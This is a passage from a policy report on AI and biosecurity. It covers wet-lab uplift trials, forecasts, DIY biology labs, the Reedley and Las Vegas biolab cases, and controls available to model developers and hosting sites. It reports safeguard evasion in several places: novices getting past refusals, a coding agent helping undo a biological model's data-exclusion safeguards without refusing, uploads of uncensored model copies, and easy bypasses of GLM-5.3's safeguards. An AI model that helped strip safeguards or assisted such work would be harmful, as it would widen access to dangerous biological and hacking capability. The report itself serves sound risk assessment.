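The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and might welcome a reassuring result. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind judging also left little room for a funder to influence the main result.

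### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for completing all three core tasks:

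| Who predicted | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would succeed, but four did. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. They mostly overestimated the beginners' ability rather than the effect of AI. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is close to the estimate from the combined analysis, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant, so they are poor evidence that superforecasters understand laboratory work better than virologists do.

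The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

That is a small change for such a surprising result, perhaps partly because the trial covered only one of the things an attacker would need. Even when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI multiplied the success rate by five, their median estimate of the outbreak risk only about doubled, to 0.7 percent. They expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

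### Novices at a computer

The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found a much larger effect in a study with no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of test questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks either with AI or with only the internet.

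AI raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is far above 1, so the effect is very unlikely to be luck. The study's summary incorrectly reports the odds ratio as "4.16 times more accurate," and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats the phrase.

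On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become better virologists. On many of the tests, the models alone did better than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 and the novices with AI scored 0.25.

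The study's best-known figure is that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues had an AI system read what participants had written about their work, rather than asking them directly. The figure is the share who gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, so someone who ran into a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. The percentages in this part of the study also fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of participants, so some people were probably counted once for each kind of task.

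Still, refusals evidently didn't stop these novices from doing far better with AI. The finding shows that the safeguards of 2025 rarely kept them from getting help with test questions on sensitive biology, but not that the same models would have helped someone who openly asked for a weapon.

Earlier studies of planning found less benefit from AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which wasn't statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI. Those studies used older models, which probably explains part of the contrast with later results.

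### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, ran a wet-lab trial with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Their task was to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin over about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

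Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Given four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but its description of the attempts accounts for only two.

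The experimenters also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and argue that such studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, since they will rarely be large enough for firm statistics. Active Site's trial shows that a larger study is possible, but the pilot's observations are useful. During preparations for the pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Participants also complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

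### Why the results differ

The usual explanation for the gap between computer tasks and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by doing. A beginner can get instructions from a model for keeping cells healthy, but still has to recognise unhealthy cells and handle cells without contaminating them. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

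Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave wrong advice about planning the DNA task. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group planned the task correctly and that only 12 of them, or 21 percent, succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41 percent.

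That figure may overstate novices' lab skill, because people who planned carefully may also have worked carefully. Even so, it weakens the view that poor lab technique will stop novices however good the advice becomes. Better models could prevent planning errors even if they don't improve anyone's technique.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. They distinguish basic manual skills, which a person can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, from an expert's ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. Active Site's results support part of this. With only the internet, 78 percent of novices learned to measure small volumes accurately and 55 percent kept cells alive. But fewer than one in five managed either of the other core tasks in eight weeks,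 so most didn't get far beyond the basic skills.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Models train on questions much like the hard ones with a single correct answer, and a novice can copy the model's answer. In a laboratory task, the novice can still fail in many ways after the model has answered correctly. Even within Zhang and colleagues' study, AI made no clear difference on one set of virology tasks, where novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, which may have removed the advantage of asking a model. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the scores.

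Participants may also not have made full use of the models. Four in ten people in Active Site's AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of their work. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that people may be slow to learn to use AI well and that outside developers may take months to build good tools around a new model. But participants who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed with the cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

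The effect of motivation is harder to judge. A paid student loses little by giving up on a frustrating experiment, while a determined attacker might practise for a year. The trial also banned study outside the sessions. More determined people would probably do better with the internet alone too, so AI wouldn't necessarily make a bigger difference for them. It might even make a smaller one, if persistence can replace some of the AI's advice.

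### What newer models might change

The models in these trials are now more than a year old. Participants at Active Site began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the seventh week. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the result is weak evidence that AI is harmless in 2026.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't show how much, because novices may still be unable to follow correct advice.

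Tests of models without people have produced similar results. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions have become too easy to distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. This addresses a weakness of older tests, which often use tidy images from published papers, but the test measures AI agents rather than beginners using AI.

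The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial in which 20 participants, acting as novices, used either Reflection's Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3 to help them write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial is too small to support such a firm conclusion, and one unusual participant had a large effect on the averages. It was also designed to compare Beam with Kimi K3, not with a search engine. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun wet-lab trials for more capable models, but no published trial on the scale of Active Site's seems to have used models from 2026.

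Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some sets of biology test questions, but took four people more than a year to set up and run. AI companies released four new leading models while the participants were in the laboratory. Righetti suggests running a large trial every six months and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are worrying. He acknowledges that this works only if the developer can reverse a release, which is impossible with open-weight models. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as AISI found in hacking, the models that Active Site tested had open-weight equivalents by early 2026.

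### Whether trained people are the better test

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials of novices test the wrong people. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from better models before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete difficult work with AI, people with some training may have been getting dangerous help for years. A safety threshold based on novices would then trigger too late.

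Two past cases give this argument some support. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefence researcher.

Some evidence also suggests that experts gain more than novices. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for people with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a clearer result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully viable, and the biologists did no laboratory work.

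Novices could still add more risk because there are far more of them than trained biologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon. A country with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists would have about 100 untrained attackers and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. For AI to add as much risk through trained attackers as through untrained ones, it would have to raise a trained attacker's chance of success by 1,000 times as many percentage points. That is possible if an untrained attacker's chance stays close to zero even with AI. The calculation assumes that trained and untrained people are equally likely to try, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt.

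The two kinds of trial therefore answer different questions, and Righetti wants both. Trials of experts are harder to run, because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience differ far more than two beginners do. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results. Researchers would still need to find two equally difficult tasks and make sure doing the first didn't make the second easier.

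Many amateur biologists have more practice than Active Site allowed its participants but less training than the biologists in Anthropic's study. No published wet-lab trial seems to have tested how much AI helps people like them.

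## Do-it-yourself biology in community and home laboratories

Many people who do biology outside institutions belong to the do-it-yourself biology movement, or DIYbio, which took shape after scientists completed a working draft of the human genome in 2000. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) describes founders who were not amateurs. Rob Carlson, who built a laboratory in his garage and wrote about it in 2005, was a university researcher. Jason Bobe, who co-founded the online forum DIYbio.org a few years later, worked for a Harvard bioengineer. Others soon moved from kitchens and garages into community laboratories, shared spaces funded by donations, membership fees and paid classes.

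Grushkin and his co-authors wrote for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, and their report includes the first survey of the movement. In early 2013, 359 people answered it online, 82 percent of them in the United States. About 83 percent had at least a college degree, and 19 percent had a doctorate or an equivalent degree in medicine or law. Their practical work was more modest. In the previous two years, 45 percent had added a gene to bacteria and only 13 percent had synthesised one. Respondents could name more than one place of work:

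| Where they did biology | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Community laboratory | 46% |
| Hackerspace (a shared workshop, mostly for electronics) | 35% |
| University, company or government laboratory | 28% |
| Home | 26% |
| Home and nowhere else | 8% |

In the report, 92 percent worked in group spaces, a figure that includes everyone except those who worked only at home. But about a quarter did at least some of their biology at home, where no colleague would see it.

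More recent surveys also find that many members have advanced degrees in the natural sciences. Europe and North America had at least 14 community laboratories in 2013. DIYbio.org's directory now lists 64 worldwide, though such lists tend to include some that have closed and miss some that never registered. Growth has been uneven. In Britain, activity peaked around 2016 and 2017, and several laboratories have since closed.

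### How community laboratories police themselves

In 2011 the Wilson Center and DIYbio.org brought together leading members of the do-it-yourself biology community, who wrote one code of ethics for the United States and a similar one for Europe. Both call for working safely, sharing what one does and using biology only for peaceful purposes. The European code adds modesty ("Know you don't know everything"). The two organisations also set up a free service through which professional safety officers answer amateurs' questions.

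The laboratories' own rules probably matter more than the codes. Most laboratories allow work only with organisms that don't cause disease, and most directors decide what people may bring in or take out. At Genspace in Brooklyn, the directors assess each new member and project. According to Kuiken's *DIYbio*, Genspace also recruited a board of outside experts in 2011 to answer safety questions and review some of the projects.

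The FBI also met prominent members at conferences in 2011 and 2012. Laboratory directors got to know an agent they could call about suspicious behaviour. The agents learned what ordinary amateur biology looks like, which made them less likely to overreact to a false alarm.

All of this depends on people joining in. A director can turn someone away but can't stop that person from working at home, and nobody enforces the codes. Some members' habits also worried Grushkin and colleagues. About 38 percent of respondents worked in more than one place and might carry experiments between them, and 8 of 212 took their waste to university laboratories, possibly without permission. Twelve of 210 had worked with material that calls for extra precautions, mostly human cells, but the survey couldn't establish where they had done this work.

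The survey also probably undercounted the people who matter most here. Only 6 percent of respondents preferred to keep their work private, but private people are less likely to answer surveys. Of the 267 respondents who gave a location, 23 worked only at home. If people who work only at home were a third as likely to respond as everyone else (an invented figure), their true share would be about 22 percent. The report was also partly a self-assessment, since the Wilson Center had helped create the codes and the advice service, and Grushkin had co-founded Genspace.

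### Accidents and self-experiments

There is little recorded evidence of accidents. A 2018 policy brief from the Global Young Academy, an association of early-career scientists, said that recent accidents counted against the movement. It also described the German government's concern in January 2017 about biology kits sold to the public. Companies make these kits, so a dangerous one would be at least as much the manufacturer's failure as the hobbyist's.

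The best-known self-experiments put only the experimenter at risk. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who has a doctorate in biophysics and had worked at NASA, injected himself with a gene-editing treatment during a talk, with no visible result. A larger group of "biohackers" inject unapproved peptides (short chains of amino acids), often on advice from online forums. In 2024 and 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent more than 50 warning letters to companies that sell or prepare peptides. Unapproved peptides are a consumer safety problem, but using them has little to do with making pathogens.

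Home laboratories usually lack the safety officers and incident-reporting procedures that university laboratories have, so a spill that makes nobody seriously ill may leave no record. The lack of reports is good evidence that amateurs haven't caused a large outbreak, but weak evidence that they haven't had minor accidents.

### The Las Vegas house and the Reedley laboratory

Police and federal agents searched two houses in Las Vegas on 31 January and 1 February 2026 and found biological material in the garage of one. The details investigators have published so far describe a storeroom, but news reports called it an illegal "biolab", and people who worry about home biology cite it as proof that someone can set up a working laboratory in a house.

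The house belonged to Jia Bei Zhu, also known as David He, who had been in federal custody for more than two years over a laboratory in Reedley, California. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that Zhu had nothing to do with any laboratory in the house. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California) describes the Californian business as a fraud. From August 2020 to March 2023, Zhu's company sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million, falsely claiming that they were American-made and that the FDA had authorised them. His employees had previously been phone salespeople, supermarket workers and stay-at-home parents.

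A customer sued, and a court-ordered inspection in 2022 found that the company's warehouse in Fresno couldn't make tests and held refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu moved the business to nearby Reedley and renamed it. A local code enforcement officer found it there in late 2022, after noticing a garden hose. In spring 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, which covered fraud, the sale of misbranded devices and lying to the FDA. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked for a new trial and the court then moved his sentencing to 14 December.

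According to prosecutors, federal agencies concluded that the pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make tests and posed no risk to humans. The explanation of Zhu's purpose is convincing, but the safety finding is harder to accept because his untrained employees worked in the same building as badly stored pathogens, and KMJ reports that investigators found at least 20 infectious agents at Reedley.

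SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by a counter-terrorism centre in Nevada, describes people moving items from California to an unlicensed laboratory site in Las Vegas, and from there to the house in late 2023. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that Zhu had planned a medical laboratory in the city but given up. Investigators think the material may be left over from that plan or from Reedley. FBI tests suggested that most of the items were parts for diagnostic kits. The others included vaccine components and older, unengineered samples of a common virus.

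The reassurance about the samples is based on few tests. Agents recovered 1,266 samples, and the FBI had tested 15 of them, with more to follow, according to SNCTC's presentation. If 5 percent of the samples had contained something worse, testing 15 at random would have missed all of it about 46 percent of the time. A housecleaner told police that several people had fallen ill after being in the house, according to The Pulse of NH's *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house*. The FBI's findings neither confirm nor explain the reported illnesses.

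The only person arrested in the Las Vegas biolab investigation was the property manager. Federal prosecutors charged him with illegally possessing a gun and dropped the case in May, according to NBC News Las Vegas' *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation*. He still faced a local charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste, KTNV reported.

On the evidence so far, no hobbyist ran either site. Zhu's business was a company with employees, customers and a commercial reason for keeping biological material, and the official accounts don't mention AI. Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, links the sites to the Chinese Communist Party and argues that they expose poor oversight of biological work. The jury convicted Zhu on charges that concerned only test kits and his lies to the FDA, but the point about oversight holds regardless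 of his connections. SNCTC also complains that nobody had clear authority to regulate or investigate such places. A dissatisfied customer and a garden hose led to the discovery of the pathogens. A hobbyist working quietly in a garage has no customers who might sue, so a lab there could be harder to discover.

### Who carried out past biological attacks

Hobbyists weren't behind the most serious biological attacks of recent decades. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had decades of training,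 a professional laboratory and access to the pathogen, so a chatbot could have helped him very little.

Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, thousands of followers and a great deal of money. It worked on biological weapons for several years, but its attempts to use them aren't known to have killed anyone. The sect killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars, but nobody died. The commune had its own medical laboratory and a nurse who directed the work.

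Aum's failure is a good reason to doubt that a lone amateur could have done better at the time. It is weaker evidence about the 2020s, because biological tools have become cheaper and easier to use, and three cases are too few to establish a rule. A group like Aum might also gain more from AI than a hobbyist would. Aum had people, money and patience, and would have benefited from an adviser who spotted its technical mistakes.

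### What AI contributed to a dog's cancer vaccine

The best-known recent example of an outsider using AI for biology is benign. Paul Conyngham, a technology consultant in Sydney, had a dog called Rosie with terminal cancer. Surgery, chemotherapy and standard immunotherapy had failed, so he used chatbots to look for other treatments and ended up helping to design a vaccine for her particular tumour. Many people shared the story as one of a man with no training who had made a vaccine with ChatGPT. The published accounts suggest this division of the work:

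| Who or what | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Conyngham | Payment for sequencing, data analysis, the final design, and persistence |
| Chatbots | A plan, explanations of the biology, help with data and paperwork, a suggestion of whom to ask |
| AlphaFold, a protein model from Google DeepMind | Predicted shapes of the tumour's mutated proteins |
| University of New South Wales | Sequencing, at least some analysis, and manufacture of the vaccine |
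| University of Queensland | Treatment of the dog, with ethical approval |

Conyngham had no background in biology. He had, however, worked in machine learning for 17 years, according to *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. He had also been a director of an Australian association for data science and AI, according to Fortune (2026). The chatbots let him apply that experience to an unfamiliar subject. Without them, he might have succeeded by hiring a specialist, or he might have given up.

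It isn't entirely clear who did the analysis. Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, quotes Pall Thordarson, whose institute made the vaccine, as saying that Conyngham identified the targets himself with AI. Bioplatforms Australia, in *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026), credits a university centre with both the sequencing and the mutation analysis. It supports that centre, so it had a reason to emphasise the centre's role. Both accounts could be true if the centre listed the mutations and Conyngham chose among them.

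Rosie received the vaccine in December 2025. Her largest tumour shrank by at least half and she regained much of her mobility, but other tumours responded less well and she needed another operation. Vets had also given her a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, and Thordarson told AFP that the team didn't know for sure what had shrunk the tumour (*One man, his dog, and ChatGPT*, The Star, 2026).

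Even if the vaccine helped, its AI-assisted design may not have been the reason. Steven Lin, a cancer researcher in Texas who wasn't involved, told Roberts that vaccines not aimed at a tumour can also make it more vulnerable to drugs like the one Rosie received. Nobody has published enough about the case to settle this. PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* notes that even the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it was, never became public. It also cites the head of a veterinary company who thinks repeating a simplified version of the work would take months.

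In August 2026 Conyngham announced that Rosie had died. He said she died because the next vaccine couldn't be made fast enough. By then he had founded a company to develop such vaccines for other dogs, and Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026) announced the company's first investment.

The case is decent evidence that AI can help a capable outsider with design and planning, but not that it can replace a laboratory, because Conyngham didn't make the vaccine or inject it. Someone with a harmful aim would have had to deceive several scientists and an ethics committee, or do without them. After the story spread, people asked the university to help with their own sick pets and relatives. They could use ChatGPT too, but they still needed a willing laboratory, and the scientist who had sequenced Rosie's genome said it was hard to help.

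### Coding agents and specialised biological models

AlphaFold is one of many AI models that learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. Biosecurity researchers used to consider these models separately from chatbots. A chatbot might explain biology to a novice, while a specialised model might help an expert design something new. In April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argued in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article from the research organisation GovAI, that this division is breaking down. They wrote that coding agents can already operate specialised models and could increasingly help people alter them or build new ones.

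Their evidence is a small experiment on safeguards. Some developers of open-weight biological models exclude data about dangerous viruses from training to make the models less useful for harm. Experts had already shown that further training can partly undo this. In March, Lukosiute, who had no experience in biology, repeated this result in a weekend with a coding agent. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused. Black, one of those experts, had needed several weeks.

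Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer and could judge whether the agent was making sensible choices, so this doesn't show that anyone can now do it. She and the agent also had published code that didn't exist when Black did the original work, and there was no control group, so nobody can say how much of the time saved was due to the agent. The altered model became clearly better at predicting its training data, but its improvement on similar data it hadn't seen wasn't statistically significant, since chance alone would produce an improvement like that about a tenth of the time. Training stopped early, so a longer run might have given a clearer result.

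The immediate danger was low because other public models already did better at the same kind of prediction. Righetti and colleagues chose the task for that reason. They worry more that developers will protect a more capable model in the same way.

Biological models also take fewer resources to build than chatbots. A private individual can't train a leading language model, but three graduate students built an open biological model as accurate as AlphaFold 3 in only four months. They were at a university, and the article includes no comparable model built by independents. Still, specialised biology is one of the few areas where a small group outside any institution might plausibly create a new capability instead of just widening access to an existing one.

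Lack of data may prevent this. Righetti and colleagues estimate that collecting the data behind AlphaFold 2 cost roughly 12,000 times as much as training the model. If harmful uses need data that nobody has collected or published, better coding agents won't help much. Righetti and colleagues think data is probably an obstacle but admit real uncertainty, and some narrow tasks may need very little data. They want governments to restrict access to the most dangerous new data and require checks on DNA orders, and they want developers of powerful biological models to verify who is using them.

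### Whether the danger is overstated

The older, reassuring view is that critics overestimate what amateur biologists can do and underestimate their ethics. Kuiken called much of the alarm "overblown", and Akst, in *Don't Fear DIYbio*, reported Grushkin's hope that researchers would start to look at the movement's benefits. The movement has taught high school students to use DNA to study local wildlife and produced cheaper laboratory equipment. Some of the predictions that Kuiken and Grushkin were answering now look silly, such as one magazine's suggestion that by 2016 anonymous biohackers might design a virus to kill the American president.

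Grushkin and colleagues advised governments to look no more than five to seven years ahead, so by their own standard, their reassuring findings from 2013 were out of date by 2020. They also expected the community to become more skilled.

A more worried view in 2026 is that the obstacles protecting the public are all getting weaker. On this view, a motivated person can learn hands-on skills without a university, because community laboratories run practical classes and put beginners next to trained biologists, and AI can explain what the classes don't cover. The Las Vegas house supposedly shows that people can also overcome the difficulty of setting up a laboratory. Checks on DNA orders are also incomplete.

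The point about skills is reasonable, though people who learn in a community laboratory do so around others who might notice something wrong. The Las Vegas example is weak because the material apparently came from a failed business, and nobody has shown that anyone did experiments in the garage. The worried view also relies on a comparison with personal computers, which spread from trained specialists to millions of careless users and some criminals. But a criminal can copy a hacking program perfectly and run it at once, whereas a copied biological method still requires materials and practice.

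The best argument for acting early is that nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, whereas companies can repair software after an attack and police can seize weapons. Waiting for a disaster before making rules is therefore much more dangerous in biology, even if a disaster is unlikely. This argument supports controlling dangerous materials more than it supports restricting amateur biology in general, because most amateurs don't work with such materials. Strict rules for everyone could also drive some people out of shared laboratories and into their garages.

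Long before chatbots could discuss biology, three-quarters of the amateurs who answered the 2013 survey opposed additional government oversight at that time, but 43 percent thought there should be some in the future. One respondent suggested introducing it when someone could make the complete genetic material of a dangerous virus at home.

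## What model developers and hosting platforms can stop

Amateur biologists need materials and somewhere to work, and the people who supply these can refuse. Anyone who wants an uncensored language model also relies on the company that trained the original, the website that hosts the altered copy and, for the largest models, maybe a firm that rents out computers. The developer has the most control, but loses nearly all of it when it publishes the weights.

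### Testing a model without its safeguards

Before publishing a model, a developer can remove the refusals itself, on the assumption that someone else will, and measure what the altered model can do. Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to do this and publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is dangerous without them, it wants the developer to restrict the release or withhold the model. It wrote in 2026 that it knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind.

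OpenAI, at least, published a study of the risks of gpt-oss in August 2025, the month it released the model. It concluded that even a version fine-tuned for harm fell short of its o3 model in biology and hacking, and that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study didn't cover terrorism as a whole, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot seems to have published anything similar for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so the complaint that developers don't publish such studies is fair for the models that matter most now.

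A model's refusals can nearly always be removed, so a developer learns little by testing only for that. It is more useful to measure what the model can do afterwards, as OpenAI did. The result still goes out of date, because a developer tests once before release, while outsiders can spend years improving the model with new data and better agent software.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

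Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a developer could instead remove dangerous documents from the data before pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

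The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training have rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

Filtering training data makes the modifier's job much harder. Someone who starts from a filtered model has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which adds capability rather than just widening access.

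But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Web search, or a user who already has the right papers, could therefore restore part of what the filter removed. The models were also about 100 times smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model may be better at working out the missing parts from ordinary biology. The tests mostly measured knowledge, which the Active Site trial suggests is a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

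Filtering training data is a much less promising way to limit hacking skill. Models learn to attack software partly by learning to write and repair it, and a developer that removed programming from the training data would ruin its product. GLM-5.3 also got much of its hacking skill from practice during post-training. Z.ai could have left out that practice, but it wanted a model that would help defenders find vulnerabilities.

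### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August. The company said in its Hugging Face model card that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in turning vulnerabilities into attacks. It had trained the model on hacking tasks, so it must have expected some improvement.

Z.ai used the two weeks for extra safety testing and gave selected security partners early access. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. This gave defenders a head start, but two weeks is little time to find a flaw, fix it and get users to install the fix. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Anthropic could have kept access to Mythos Preview restricted for longer.

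The two-week delay didn't produce strong safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues could still get past them easily. Nobody outside Z.ai has published a comparison of the model before and after the delay, so the extra work may have helped a little or not at all.

Outside testers also published their findings too late to affect the release. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own 32 days after. CAISI and AISI published their results for Kimi K3 before its release, on 23 July, but Moonshot still released the weights four days later. A delay would help more if independent testers had access to the model throughout and the developer had agreed beforehand which results would make it withhold the weights.

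Z.ai's licence for the weights on Hugging Face also requires any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to customers as a service. This applies to large cloud companies, which already have security teams. Venice's reported revenue is less than 1 percent of the threshold, and the start-up selling an uncensored GLM-5.3 is presumably far below it too.

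### Hugging Face's rules and the October removal

Once the weights are public, the websites that host altered versions have the next chance to act. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Its content policy, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas has archived, covers hacking in one short passage. The passage bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Another archived clause lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes.

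Uploaders have a stricter duty on child abuse and pro-terror material. They must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their models could produce it, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face added this duty after warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which had found Australians using models from the site to make child abuse images, some depicting real children. The regulator compares model hosts to app stores and can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if Hugging Face doesn't enforce its terms.

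No rule in these passages bans removing refusals as such. But on a strict reading, many uncensored models might breach the duty on terrorism. The two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with at least 89 percent of requests, and it is hard to see how removing a model's refusals minimises the terrorism risk.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The maker claimed that this model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different account described its version as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked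 why it had removed one model and not the others.

Perhaps Hugging Face looks at a model's stated purpose, and only when someone complains. That would fit its record on sexual deepfakes. Its rules on those are much clearer, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models that plainly broke them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide also explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, which could easily put off a woman who has found a model of herself.

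An uploader can easily evade a rule about stated purpose by deleting two words from a filename and keeping the same weights. Under its slightly broader *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub judges a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. That policy covers child abuse material, extremist propaganda and non-consensual sexual images, so it doesn't settle what to do about hacking models.

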